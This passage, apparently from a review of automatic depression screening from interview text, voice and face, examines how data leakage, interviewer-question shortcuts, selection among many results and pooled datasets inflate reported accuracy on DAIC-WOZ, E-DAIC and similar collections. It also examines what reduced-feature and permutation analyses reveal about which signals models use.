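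The voice and face data could still have contributed, because they influenced which videos the system rated as low risk. A fair test would give the text-only version the same second reading. If its accuracy also rose to about 92%, the voice and face data would have added nothing.

Fu and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a similar system, which rereads the transcript when the text and audio-visual assessments disagree. They compared this with rereading the same number of transcripts chosen at random. On D-Vlog, accuracy was 93.52% with no rereading, 93.91% with random rereading and 94.17% with rereading after a disagreement. More than half of the gain came from rereading alone, and the other 0.26 points amount to about one video in 400. On LMVD, the other collection of video blogs, random rereading slightly lowered accuracy, while rereading after a disagreement raised it from 82.72% to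 83.16%. The voice and face seem to help show where the text assessment is wrong, but the benefit is small.

D-Vlog also favours text because its labels depend on what speakers said. Yoon and colleagues had four college students watch the videos with automatic transcripts and label a video "depression" if the speaker talked about current symptoms. The labelling used no questionnaire or clinical assessment. Someone who looked and sounded depressed but never mentioned symptoms would have been labelled not depressed, so a system that detected depression from that person's face would have lost accuracy. The video-only version of *DepressionAgent* classified no one as depressed.

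### Chance and selection

In small test sets, a few people can determine whether fusion appears to work. In Kang and colleagues' study, combining text with conversational timing raised macro-F1 from 0.631 to 0.669. The combined model differed from the timing-only model on two of the 45 test participants and was right both times. It also corrected ten of the text-only model's decisions, but got eight wrong that the text-only model had right. Kang and colleagues resampled the participants to calculate 95% intervals for the improvement, and all the intervals include or touch zero.

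The same problem makes it hard to say which modality helps. In *Towards Stable Cross-Domain Depression Recognition under Missing Modalities*, adding audio to text raised the F1 score on DAIC-WOZ from 0.643 to 0.697, but adding video as well lowered it to 0.614. The accuracies imply that the model classified 33 of 46 people correctly with text and 38 of 46 with text and audio. The results with video appear to come from only 44 people, so the groups compared aren't identical.

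On other datasets in the same paper, the gain from adding sound and video to text depended heavily on the quality of the text model. F1 rose from 0.475 to 0.694 on German recordings, which the researchers had transcribed automatically and then machine-translated into English. On the Chinese CMDC interviews, text alone already had a perfect score, so the other modalities could not improve it.

Choosing model settings on a small sample adds to the uncertainty. Kang and colleagues tested weights in steps of 0.1 and cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, which makes 1,254 possible settings for three modalities. They chose among these using data from 33 people. The chosen setting weighted timing at 0.7, text at 0.3 and voice at zero. Its macro-F1 was 0.804 on those 33 people but 0.669 on the test set.

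Tuning the weights does not explain the whole gain, since a plain average of text and timing still scored 0.650 on the test set. But the weight of zero for the voice was chosen on 33 people, so it is weak evidence that the voice is useless. Weber and colleagues cite a larger drop, in a system combining audio, video and text whose F1 score fell from 0.96 on the development set to 0.67 on the test set.

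### Testing for new information

A modality adds information if it still separates cases from non-cases among people with the same text score. Researchers can check this by fitting a simple model to the separate predictions:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × text score + c × speech score

If c, the coefficient on the speech score, is zero, the speech score adds nothing to the text score in this model, however accurate it is alone. A positive c could be a chance result in the people used to fit the model, so the combined model also has to predict better than the text score alone for new people.

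A comparison between a combined model and a text-only model should use the same participants and data splits for both, with equal effort spent on tuning each. To rule out the possibility that the combined model does better only because it is larger, researchers can train a control model of the same size that receives each participant's own text but someone else's voice and face. If the combined model outperforms this control, that is much better evidence that voice and face add information than if it outperforms a smaller text-only model.

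The extra modality may still carry information about something other than depression, such as which group a participant came from. Kiuchi, Kashihara and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Multimodal AI for Same-Session Estimation of PHQ-9 Screen-Positive Status*, a preregistered study of 103 people in Japan, 24 of whom had a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more. Counsellors interviewed each participant by video for about half an hour. The researchers reduced each of four sets of features (two from the voice, one from the face and one from the text) to a single score per person, then combined these scores with a variable showing whether the participant was in the adult or the child group.

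The combined model had an average AUC of 0.576 over 25 rounds of cross-validation. A model that used only the participant's age group (adult or child) reached 0.612, because 45% of the children screened positive compared with 18% of the adults. Among adults alone, the interview features gave an AUC of 0.509, which is close to chance.

Interviews may still contain a signal despite these results, because the difference between the two models is well within the range of chance and reducing hundreds of features to one score may have discarded useful information. Leaving out the text raised the AUC from 0.576 to 0.618, but this is more likely to be noise than a sign that transcripts make predictions worse.

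Kiuchi and colleagues also estimated how many people they would need to compare two of their models precisely on average precision, which measures how well a model ranks cases ahead of non-cases. Measuring the difference with a 95% interval 0.02 wide would take about 800 people, about 17 times the size of the DAIC-WOZ test set. About 186 of them would be people who screened positive.

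## How test design inflates reported accuracy

A test is meant to estimate how well a model would screen new people. The estimate is too high if information about the test participants reaches the model during training (leakage). It is also too high if the recordings contain cues that would be missing in a clinic, or if researchers try many models and report the one that happened to do best.

Such faults are common in studies of DAIC-WOZ, the collection of 189 interviews with Ellie. *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning* (Danylenko and Unold, 2025) examined in detail 66 papers that use it to estimate depression severity. Only five described their data, model and training fully enough for others to repeat the work.

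| Weakness | Papers, out of 66 | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Ran each experiment only once | 54 | – |
| Gave no result on a held-out test set | 46 | – |
| Used the interviewer's side of the conversation | 28 | 17 |
| Put the same participant in training and evaluation data | 6 | 16 |

The five reproducible papers have some of these weaknesses too. Three of them used transcripts, and all three included Ellie's prompts.

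In *The Illusion of Detection*, Sha, Qualter and colleagues re-examined 25 speech studies from an earlier review and concluded that 12 had leakage or a high risk of it. Some of these verdicts rest on weak evidence. Two are based on training and validation curves that looked suspiciously similar, and one on the paper being about speaker identity.

The 12 flagged studies did no better than the other 13. Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) averages 0.57 for the flagged studies and 0.56 for the others. Undetected faults may have inflated the unflagged studies' results too, or leakage may have inflated published results less than experiments suggest it can.

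### The same speaker in training and test data

Researchers often cut each interview into short segments to get more training examples and give every segment the participant's label. If they then split the segments randomly into training and test data, the same people end up in both. A model can then label test segments correctly by recognizing the speaker's voice, without having learned anything about how depression sounds.

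In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh and colleagues measured how speaker overlap between training and test sets affects accuracy on DAIC-WOZ. They tested on half of the segments from each of 38 speakers. One training set had 5,117 segments from the other 151 speakers. The second was the same size, but 714 of its segments came from the unused halves of the test speakers' interviews. The table gives the accuracy of models built on wav2vec 2.0 and XLS-R, two pretrained speech encoders.

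| Fine-tuned model | Test speakers unseen | Test speakers partly seen |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, last layer | 58.7% | 97.7% |
| wav2vec 2.0, all layers | 70.3% | 98.3% |
| XLS-R with eGeMAPS features | 58.7% | 67.0% |

The clean results are poor. One variant in the study has an accuracy of 54.8% in both settings, and its F1 score is what a model would get by giving every segment the same label. If the variant is doing that, the 58.7% accuracy is only about four points better than using one label throughout.

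The models that gained most from the overlap were also good at recognising speakers. The first of these identified the correct speaker, out of 38, for 91% of segments. The XLS-R model did so for only 5% and gained much less from the overlap.

Yeh and colleagues tried to remove the speaker's identity from an encoder's output with adversarial training, which penalises the encoder when a second network can identify the speaker from that output. Accuracy on unseen speakers rose from 58.7% to 62.4% for one model but fell from 70.3% to 66.6% for the other.

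Speaker overlap inflates accuracy so much because a recording carries far more information about who is speaking than about how depressed they are. In *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity*, Yeh, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) averaged pitch, pitch range, loudness and word length over each half of the DAIC-WOZ interviews. The averages from the two halves agreed closely, with a consistency of 0.84 to 0.996, where 1 is perfect. But none of the averages correlated above 0.044 with PHQ-8 scores. Each participant gave only one interview, so some of that consistency could come from the microphone and the room.

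Even a simple classifier can score higher when the same speakers appear in the training and test data. Sha and colleagues gave each recording the majority label of the five most similar training recordings. All participants read the same passage aloud, so word choice could not identify them. Sensitivity rose from 0.42 to 0.60 when the training data included the other half of the test speakers' recordings. Accuracy rose only from 0.65 to 0.67 because few participants were depressed.

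Leakage can also make the model itself worse. Danylenko and Unold trained models on short pieces of speech from DAIC-WOZ and set aside a fifth of the participants for testing. When the remaining participants could appear in both the training and validation data, the audio model's mean absolute error on the validation data fell from 4.98 to 3.60 PHQ-8 points. On the test participants, it rose from 5.00 to 5.37, worse than the 5.15 from always guessing the average. Training was set to stop once the validation error stopped improving. With leakage, that error kept falling, so training ran longer and the model fitted individual speakers more closely.

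The leak made less difference to the text model, whose validation error fell from 4.76 to 4.51. Words probably identify a person less reliably than a voice does.

To prevent this leakage, researchers have to assign each person to one part of the data before cutting up any recordings. A clinic would often have earlier recordings of the same patient, and Yeh and colleagues describe their test with overlapping participants as a simulation of repeated diagnosis. But each DAIC-WOZ participant has only one interview and one label, so a model that repeats the old label is always right. With a returning patient, that model would be wrong whenever the patient's condition had changed.

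### Test participants in artificial training data

Splitting by person is not enough if researchers then blend people together. With so few participants, many studies add artificial ones, a step called augmentation. One method, MixUp, averages the features of two real people:

new features = λ × person A + (1 − λ) × person B

In *Leakage-Free Multimodal Depression Screening*, Hamza-Cherif and Settouti (2026) created each artificial participant by mixing data from two real people. They drew the mixing weight, λ, at random from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1, so roughly half of the artificial participants are weighted at least 90% towards one person. Each artificial participant takes the label of the person who contributes more.

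One study compared a clean and a deliberately leaky version of a method that pairs participants, using 180 people from DAIC-WOZ, 36 of whom formed the test set. The clean version paired training participants only with each other, while the leaky version could pair them with anyone, including test participants.

By a rough estimate, about 200 of 250 candidates would have a training participant as A. About 40 of those would have a test participant as B, and in half of the 40 the test participant would contribute more than A. The model would therefore train on about 20 artificial people, each made mostly from a test participant's data and carrying that participant's correct label.

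| Model | Leaky macro-F1 | Clean macro-F1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and face, late fusion | 0.822 | 0.521 | 0.301 |
| Text and face, early fusion | 0.795 | 0.500 | 0.295 |
| Text, face and voice, late fusion | 0.785 | 0.514 | 0.270 |
| Text, face and voice, early fusion | 0.803 | 0.474 | 0.329 |

Leakage raised the scores, averaged over five random splits, by 27 to 33 percentage points, making a model that barely works look ready for use. Hamza-Cherif and Settouti acknowledge that the comparison does not isolate a single cause. The leaky version had fewer artificial participants, and some of them also entered the validation data used to choose the cut-off and the final model.

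The study's main results come from a clean five-fold cross-validation on all 180 participants. Late fusion of the three modalities had an average macro-F1 of 0.532 and an AUC of 0.558. It flagged 23 of the 56 depressed participants and 41 of the 124 others, for an accuracy of 59%, compared with 69% for flagging nobody.

In Hamza-Cherif and Settouti's study, a model combining text, face and voice reached a macro-F1 of 0.532, no better than the better of two face models alone (0.539). They emphasise the gain from adding voice to text and face, which scored 0.446 together. Where those two models disagreed, the one with voice was right about 25 people and the one without it about 9 (p = 0.01). But the text-and-face model was an unusually weak baseline, scoring below both text alone (0.519) and voice alone (0.528).

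They also ran a permutation test, shuffling one modality at a time across the test participants and measuring how much accuracy fell. The table gives averages over 500 shuffles for their two best three-modality models.

| Model | Shuffled modality | Fall in macro-F1 | Fall in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | Text | 0.039 | 0.006 |
| Early fusion | Face | 0.035 | 0.057 |
| Early fusion | Voice | 0.016 | 0.005 |
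| Late fusion | Text | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| Late fusion | Face | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| Late fusion | Voice | 0.020 | 0.013 |

Text contributes most to both models when measured by macro-F1, but facial data contributes most when measured by AUC. These rankings are weak evidence about either modality because both models perform close to chance and have little accuracy to lose. The early-fusion model had an AUC of 0.547, so a drop of 0.057 is enough to put it slightly below chance, and its AUC varied by more than that from fold to fold.

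A further test used models trained on 189 participants to classify 86 new ones from E-DAIC. Text alone had a macro-F1 of 0.657 and an AUC of 0.710, and all three modalities together had 0.621 and 0.676. These scores are higher than those from the main experiment, but the new participants also talked to Ellie and filled in the same questionnaire, so Hamza-Cherif and Settouti do not count this as validation on an independent dataset.

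### Labels that contradict the questionnaire

While preparing the E-DAIC data, Hamza-Cherif and Settouti found that 20 of the 275 records have a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more but an official label of "not depressed". No record has the opposite error. Labeling participants by their scores raises the number who are screen-positive from 66 to 86.

This fault can lower scores as well as raise them. A model that predicted every PHQ-8 score correctly would appear to raise 20 false alarms when scored against the official labels, and its macro-F1 would be 0.91 instead of 1. A model trained on the official labels also learns to classify nearly a quarter of the screen-positive people as healthy. Two studies that use different labels are not comparable, even if both report results on E-DAIC.

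The error still appears in recent work. *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* (Sadeghi, Richer and colleagues, 2026) defines depression as a PHQ-8 score of at least 10, but its dataset description lists 20 people with such scores in the non-depressed group, including two who scored 15 or higher. Researchers can avoid the problem by deriving the labels from the scores and saying so.

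### The interviewer's questions as a shortcut

In DAIC-WOZ, Ellie may ask whether a participant has ever been diagnosed with depression. If the participant says yes, she asks how long ago that was and whether they still go to therapy. A model given only Ellie's side of the conversation can therefore often infer the participant's answer.

Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues were the first to report this shortcut, in *DAIC-WOZ* (2024). They trained one model on participants' words and another on Ellie's. On the 35 development interviews, the participant model had a macro-F1 of 0.85 and the Ellie model 0.88. Flagging only people whom both models flagged raised the score to 0.90, then the best text-only result on the dataset. The three scores correspond to five, four and three errors, so the ranking depends on one or two people.

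Stronger evidence comes from which parts of the interview the models relied on. The participant model used words from all parts, while the Ellie model relied mostly on a short stretch in the second half, where the questions turn to past mental-health problems. Another of Burdisso and colleagues' Ellie-only models scored 0.84 when given either the whole interview or just the second half, but 0.60 when given just the first half.

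Watawana and colleagues repeated the comparison on three collections, using Longformer, a language model for long documents, and a graph network that relies more on individual keywords. The table gives macro-F1 on development data, except for the Italian ANDROIDS interviews, where it gives the average across five folds.

| Collection | Model | Participant's words | Interviewer's words |
|---|---|---|---|
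| ANDROIDS | Longformer | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| ANDROIDS | Graph network | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Longformer | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Graph network | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| E-DAIC | Longformer | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| E-DAIC | Graph network | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The interviewer's words gave the better result in five of the six comparisons. The gap is widest for Longformer on ANDROIDS, where a human interviewer was told to say as little as possible. The graph network used questions about family, work and the past week. Watawana and colleagues do not establish why these questions differ between the groups. The interviewers may have known who was a patient and phrased their questions differently, or the automatic transcripts may have differed.

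Results on the separate test sets are less clear. On DAIC-WOZ, the graph network still did slightly better with Ellie's words (0.62 against 0.59), but Longformer did much worse with them (0.53 against 0.68). On E-DAIC, Longformer scored 0.56 with the interviewer's words and 0.40 with the participant's.

Both versions of the graph network scored 26 points lower on the DAIC-WOZ test set than on its development set. Watawana and colleagues chose the best of several configurations on the development set, which probably explains part of the drop. Choosing the configuration this way may therefore have inflated the published development-set scores more than the shortcut did.

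Even where the shortcut works, it is of little use for screening because it mainly finds people who have already been diagnosed or treated. It would also fail in any clinic that asked different questions.

Researchers can reduce this problem by deleting the interviewer's turns from both the audio and the transcript, but a participant who says "yes, I still see my therapist" still gives away the same information. As a further check, they can train a second model on the interviewer's words alone. If it performs about as well as the main model, the interview script may account for much of the result.

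### Choosing the best of many results

A small test set gives an imprecise score. If a model's true accuracy is 75%, its score on the 56 people in the E-DAIC test set will usually fall between about 64% and 86%. This error is as likely to lower a score as to raise it, but when researchers choose the highest of several scores, they tend to pick one that it raised. If 96 models all had a true accuracy of 75% and made unrelated errors, the highest score would probably be close to 90%. Real models tend to misjudge the same people, so the inflation is smaller in practice.

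Ishikawa and Duke tested how far test design affects model rankings on E-DAIC. They built 96 models from eight combinations of modalities, two ways of summarising each interview and six learning algorithms. They ranked the models once by cross-validation on the 219 people outside the test set and once by macro-F1 on the 56 people in it.

The models' rankings in cross-validation and on the test set agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.70. No model placed in the top three in both. The best model in cross-validation came 20th on the test set, and the best model on the test set had come 41st in cross-validation.

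Ishikawa and Duke then redrew the 56 test participants at random 4,000 times, allowing repeats, and ranked the models again each time. The original winner came first in only 32% of the draws, and its position ranged from about 1st to 19th. A lead of a point or two over the previous best on this test set therefore does not show that a new method is better. The rankings are unstable partly because of chance and partly because the test interviews differ from the others.

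Even a single model's accuracy can vary with its seed, a number that fixes the random choices usually involved in training. Sha and colleagues ran their nearest-recordings method with 50 seeds and got accuracies from 0.50 to 0.76. The seed also determined who was in the test set, so this range partly reflects differences between test sets. Only one of the 25 studies they reviewed had used several seeds.

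Leave-one-person-out testing makes better use of a small dataset. Ishikawa and Duke trained a model on 274 E-DAIC participants, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for all 275. Their best model combined text embeddings with a language model's estimate of the probability of depression, and reached a macro-F1 of 0.723, which they believe is the highest result under this kind of test. It correctly flagged 54 of the 86 screen-positive participants (sensitivity 0.63) and wrongly flagged 34 of the other 189 (specificity 0.82).

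Adding the embeddings to the language model's estimate raised macro-F1 from 0.686 to 0.723 but lowered the AUC from 0.825 to 0.768.

This method tests every participant once, so the result does not depend on a single group of 56. Researchers who try many models this way and report the best one will still overstate its accuracy, unless they choose the model again in each round without using the person left out. Repeating the experiment with several seeds and reporting the average with an interval also makes a lucky result easier to recognise.

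### Results on other collections

A model can score well on new people from the same dataset and still depend on that dataset's language, equipment or interview format. External validation checks for this by testing the finished model on recordings from another source.

Ishikawa and Duke tested two published systems that look almost perfect on their own data. The first classifies transcripts from the Chinese CMDC interviews. In their reproduction, it had an F1 score of 0.950 and an AUC of 0.980 on CMDC participants it had not been trained on. They then applied it unchanged to four other collections, including PDCH, a set of Chinese consultations in which clinicians rated severity.

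| Tested on | People | Macro-F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODMA (Chinese) | 36 | 0.265 | 0.672 |
| PDCH (Chinese), three severity cut-offs | 62 | 0.127 to 0.446 | 0.422 to 0.564 |
| E-DAIC (English) | 275 | 0.238 | 0.579 |
| ANDROIDS (Italian) | 116 | 0.420 | 0.468 |

Some of the lowest macro-F1 scores reflect a failed cut-off. The Chinese system scored 0.238 on E-DAIC, exactly what a model would score by flagging all 275 participants, so it probably flagged everyone. A new cut-off chosen on local recordings could help where the AUC is well above 0.5, as it is on MODMA, though that result is uncertain because it comes from only 36 people. A new cut-off could do little on the other collections, where the system ranked people scarcely better than chance.

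The second system was trained on the audio and transcripts of the ANDROIDS interviews and had a macro-F1 of 0.955 on that dataset. The table gives its AUC on other datasets.

| Tested on | Audio | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMDC | 0.768 | 0.288 | 0.630 |
| PDCH | 0.625 | 0.468 | 0.520 |
| E-DAIC | 0.518 | 0.553 | 0.524 |
| MODMA | 0.482 | 0.378 | 0.425 |

Audio transferred best to three of the four collections, although its AUC on MODMA was below 0.5. Ishikawa and Duke warn against concluding that voice is generally the better modality. The text component uses an encoder trained on Italian, so it was unlikely to work well on Chinese or English transcripts. Their separate experiment on how much participants talk about symptoms gives another reason why text might transfer poorly, since interviews differ in how much of this talk they prompt.

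Other studies found better transfer. In *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?*, Sadeghi and colleagues trained models on facial movements, head position and gaze from a German trial of 128 people with depression and 128 healthy controls. The models classified depression in E-DAIC with an AUC of 0.70, although their severity predictions transferred less well. Hamza-Cherif and Settouti got only 0.515 from similar measurements when they trained and tested within E-DAIC. The German labels came from clinical interviews, and the features described variation over time as well as averages, so either could have helped. Sadeghi and colleagues also compared training data from several phases of the trial, so selecting among them may have raised the 0.70.

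*Foundation Model-based Evaluation of Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) reports that models trained on English datasets, including DAIC-WOZ, mostly kept a weighted F1 above 70% to 80% on other data, while those trained on MODMA transferred poorly. The English results may overstate how well these models detect depression, because they also cover Alzheimer's disease and because weighted F1 gives most weight to the larger group.

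Sha and colleagues tested voice alone on a larger collection of recordings from Bridge2AI, a project that recruits patients at five specialty clinics in North America. Of the 773 people with a PHQ-9 score, 100 had screened positive. When no speaker appeared in both the training and test sets, three standard classifiers did little better than guessing, with an average Youden's J between 0.01 and 0.08 over 50 random seeds (0 is chance).

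By comparison, the sensitivity and specificity in Kintsugi's validation study give a J of 0.45 among people who received a definite result. Differences between the two tests could explain the gap. Sha and colleagues used recordings of participants reading a passage, so their models could not use word choice, and they did not tune the models. Many Bridge2AI patients also have neurological or voice disorders, which could hide any effect of depression on the voice.

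### Pooling several collections

Combining collections looks like a way around both small samples and dependence on a single source, but it can create a new shortcut. Suppose half of the 100 people in collection A are depressed, compared with 10 of the 100 in collection B. A model that recognises only the collection can give everyone in A a higher score than everyone in B. There are 60 × 140 = 8,400 pairs of a depressed and a non-depressed person. The model ranks 4,500 of them correctly and 500 wrongly, and the other 3,400 are ties, which count as half:

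AUC = (4,500 + 3,400 / 2) / 8,400 = 0.74

The model would therefore look moderately accurate without using any sign of depression.

Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, applied this calculation to five collections with 590 speakers, where the share of depressed people ranges from 11% to 52%. Predicting depression from the collection alone gives an AUC of 0.697. Speech models can easily pick up this cue, since a simple classifier identified the collection from the sound with at least 97.5% accuracy.

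When Polak and colleagues mixed all five collections and split them by speaker, the AUC was between 0.63 and 0.73, depending on the speech features. When they held out one whole collection at a time, the AUC was between 0.43 and 0.48, which is no better than chance.

Two further experiments by Polak and colleagues link part of this gap to differences between collections in the share of participants who were depressed. In the first, they shuffled the depression labels within each collection so that the voice could no longer predict them, and mixed testing still scored 0.06 higher on average. In the second, they removed participants until about 19% of each collection was depressed, which cut the gap for one of the speech encoders from 0.206 to 0.023. When they removed a similar number of people without changing the proportions, the gap was 0.209.

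Polak and colleagues recommend publishing the make-up of a pooled dataset and the AUC obtainable from the collection alone, and testing on a held-out collection before claiming that a model generalises. They do not suggest discarding data in practice. Weighting people differently in training, which keeps everyone in the dataset, halved the gap for eGeMAPS features but hardly changed it for the speech encoder.

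## Which signals the predictions depend on: reduced-feature models

A test score measures how well a model works on a set of recordings, but doesn't show which parts of the recordings the model uses. A model that receives voice, face and text may depend almost entirely on one of them, or on something incidental such as the length of the interview. Researchers study this with reduced-feature models, which receive only some of the inputs, and with methods that alter or analyse the inputs of a trained model. These methods often disagree about the same model because they measure different things.

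### Selecting features and refitting

Feature selection starts with a long list of measurements and keeps the most useful ones. Recursive feature elimination, a common method, trains a model on every feature, drops those with the least weight, and repeats until a set number remain. A model with 20 features is easier to inspect than one with 300 and less able to fit noise.

Researchers must select features using only the training data. In cross-validation, this means selecting them afresh in each round, without the people held back for testing. Suppose researchers measure 150 features in 189 people, none of them related to depression. The best feature will still have a correlation of about 0.2 with the labels by chance, and the best 20 combined could reach about 0.6. A model built on those features will look useful if it is tested on the same people, but its expected correlation in new people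 is zero.

Ablation means retraining a model without one of its inputs, using the same people and settings, and comparing its performance with the original model's. *Feature Importance* (2023) discusses a version for single features called LOCO, short for "leave out covariates". If performance drops only slightly, the input may have been useless, or the remaining inputs may carry the same information.

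Trivial baselines show how accurate predictions can be without using any signs of depression. One baseline predicts the average score for everyone, and others use only the participant's age group or number of utterances. Unless a complex model beats these baselines, we can learn little from its choice of features.

### Shuffling and SHAP values

A permutation test shuffles one input across participants without retraining the model. If researchers shuffle the audio, the model receives one person's words and face with another person's voice. The number of predictions that change shows how much the model relies on the voice, and the drop in accuracy shows how much that reliance helps.

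SHAP values explain a single prediction by dividing the difference between it and the model's average prediction among the features. If the average probability is 0.30 and one person's is 0.58, SHAP might assign +0.25 to the text, +0.05 to the voice and −0.02 to the face. The method comes from game theory, with features as the "players", as *Covered Information Disentanglement* (2021) explains. Each feature's value is the average change in the prediction when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features. Features can then be ranked by their average absolute SHAP value over many people.

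SHAP can rank features even when the model predicts poorly. In *A randomised cross over trial examining the linguistic markers of depression*, positive tone ranked first among the linguistic features for predicting depressive symptoms. But the model explained only 8% of the variation in those symptoms, and the anxiety model explained 3%.

### Why the methods disagree

Suppose a model averages two identical features, each with a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, and that the features and the outcome all have a standard deviation of 1. Shuffling one copy halves the covariance between the average and the outcome, from 0.5 to 0.25. It also reduces the standard deviation of the average from 1 to 0.71, because the two copies now vary independently. The correlation therefore falls to 0.25 / 0.71, or 0.35. If the same copy is removed and the model retrained, the correlation stays at 0.5, because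 the other copy contains all the information.

| Method | Importance of one copy | Importance of both together |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation when used alone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fall in correlation after shuffling | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Fall after removal and retraining | 0 | 0.50 |
| Average gain over all orders, as in SHAP | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The results of all four methods agree for the pair of copies but differ for the individual copies. The results for each copy also depend on how the model weights them. A model that put all its weight on the first copy would make the same predictions, but shuffling that copy would cut the correlation to zero, and shuffling the second would have no effect.

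Retraining after the shuffle does not solve the problem. *Interpretable Models via Pairwise permutations algorithm* (2021) notes that this variant understates the importance of correlated features, because the model can use the remaining ones instead. *Covered Information Disentanglement* mentions shuffling correlated features together as one remedy. Shuffling a whole modality does this for features within the modality, but text and voice can still carry some of the same information.

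Shuffling can also produce combinations of values that no real person could have. Someone who is silent for most of an answer cannot also have a high speech rate, because the rate is calculated over the whole answer, including pauses. If researchers shuffle only the pauses, the model receives such combinations and has to extrapolate far beyond its training data. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) examines this problem with simulated data in which two of ten features were correlated. It concludes that permutation methods are misleading when a flexible model is used with correlated features, and that a sound measure of importance requires training at least one more model.

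A feature can even be important to a model without being related to depression. Suppose a loudness measurement is the sum of a depression signal and unrelated background noise, and a second feature measures only the noise. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the depression signal. If the signal and the noise have equal variance, shuffling the noise feature cuts the model's correlation with depression from 1 to 0.58. Such a feature is called a suppressor variable. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives mathematically how importance methods, including permutation, treat these features.

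### SIGMA with and without each modality

Tang and colleagues applied several of these methods to SIGMA. SIGMA uses a recurrent network to process the text, sound and face sequences separately, each in both directions. Cross-attention then links each modality to the other two.

The table gives results for the 56 test participants, averaged over five training runs. The errors are in PHQ-8 points.

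| Input | CCC | RMSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.746 | 4.08 | 3.36 |
| Audio | 0.002 | 6.40 | 5.38 |
| Video | 0.016 | 6.37 | 5.39 |
| Text and audio | 0.766 | 4.15 | 3.31 |
| Text and video | 0.763 | 4.14 | 3.31 |
| All three | 0.762 | 4.13 | 3.30 |

Almost all of the accuracy comes from text. Adding audio and video raised the CCC by 0.016, less than half the standard deviation between text-only runs (0.039), and made the RMSE slightly worse. Audio and video alone were no better than predicting an average score for everyone. Averaging each modality's contribution over both orders of adding text and audio attributes 0.755 of the combined model's 0.766 CCC to text and 0.011 to audio.

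The permutation test gave a similar result. Shuffling the transcripts across the test participants changed 81% to 82% of the predicted totals. Shuffling the video changed 5%, or about three people's totals, and shuffling the audio changed none. For this test, Tang and colleagues calculated each total by adding up the most probable answer to each question. Because these totals are whole numbers, shuffling the audio may have shifted the underlying probabilities slightly without changing any total.

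These results are strong evidence of which signals SIGMA depends on, but weaker evidence of how useful voices and faces can be for screening. Averaging the sound and face measurements over each utterance removes most of the timing within the utterance, and Sadeghi and colleagues got better results on E-DAIC with facial features that describe variation over time.

The training procedure also favoured text. Tang and colleagues trained the text component first and froze it before adding the other modalities, so the combined model started with a working text component that could not adapt to the audio or video. This explains part of the near-perfect correlation (0.995) between the totals from text alone and those from all three modalities. The training order cannot explain why audio and video failed on their own, because those models had no text component. Tang and colleagues also used cross-validation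 to choose the sentence encoder from six candidates, but they do not describe a similar selection for the audio and video features. That cross-validation included the test participants, which may have raised the text results a little.

The experiment also did not really test cross-attention, because the trained cross-attention gave every utterance equal weight and so only averaged them. Replacing it with attention within each modality lowered the CCC by no more than 0.004. Tang and colleagues attribute the equal weighting to the network itself, which passed small values into the attention layers without rescaling them. Cross-attention that could pick out particular moments might do better.

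Ishikawa and Duke's leave-one-person-out test on E-DAIC is another check on text's lead, with a different test design. Adding audio and video did not consistently improve on their best text-based model. However, their network using only text embeddings was much weaker than SIGMA. The network's macro-F1 was 0.621, and it found 43 of the 86 screen-positive participants and wrongly flagged 48 of the other 189.

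### SIGMA as a screening tool

SIGMA's AUC of 0.89 on the test set may overstate its performance. Its AUC was only 0.76 on the 56 development participants, even though Tang and colleagues used that group to choose settings, which should have raised the figure. The test participants have a wider range of PHQ-8 scores, and people whose scores are far apart are easier to rank. Both AUCs are also imprecise, because only 21 test participants and 15 development participants screened positive.

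SIGMA's sensitivity of 0.59 at the usual cut-off is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs. Choosing another cut-off on the development data did not improve the results. In principle, a clinic could run SIGMA without a camera and lose almost no accuracy.

Deleting the interviewer's speech improved SIGMA more than any other change. When Tang and colleagues put it back and retrained, the CCC fell by between 0.027 and 0.089, depending on the combination of modalities. This is surprising, since other models have used Ellie's questions as a shortcut. The shortcut may not have worked on the test set because Ellie was fully automatic in every test interview, whereas a person controlled her in some of the training ones. Ellie also took a larger share of the turns in the test set (a median of 12.7%, compared with 7.4% in training).

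### Interview length as a hidden cue

Tang and colleagues also found a flaw that could affect other studies of these recordings. A simple formula using only the number of participant utterances had a CCC of 0.141 on the test set and 0.144 on the development set. This signal is weak, but far stronger than any found with SIGMA in the audio or video.

A network can detect the length of an interview without receiving it as a feature. Programs usually pad shorter interviews with zeros until all have the same number of rows, which is 203 in SIGMA. An interview with 80 utterances gets 123 rows of zeros, and one with 190 gets 13. If a network processes the rows in both directions, it starts with these zeros when it runs from the last row to the first, so its internal state when it reaches the real utterances depends on how many zeros it has processed.

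SIGMA avoids this with packing, which marks the end of each interview for the network. When Tang and colleagues switched packing off and retrained, the CCC of the audio-only and video-only models rose from nearly zero to about 0.2. Since nothing else had changed, the padding must account for the improvement. Earlier studies that report moderate accuracy from the voice or face on these interviews may have benefited from the same cue, unless they excluded the zeros, by packing or otherwise.

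*Prediction of Depression Severity Based on the Prosodic and Semantic Features* (2022) found no significant difference in the duration of DAIC-WOZ recordings between participants with PHQ-8 scores above 10 (998 seconds on average) and the rest (951 seconds), but this does not rule out a link between length and depression. The higher-scoring group had shorter sentences, at 7.4 words compared with 8.8. People who talk for the same time in shorter sentences produce more of them, so the number of utterances could be related to depression even if duration is not. The 47-second gap is also only about a sixth of the standard deviation, too small to detect reliably with fewer than 200 people.

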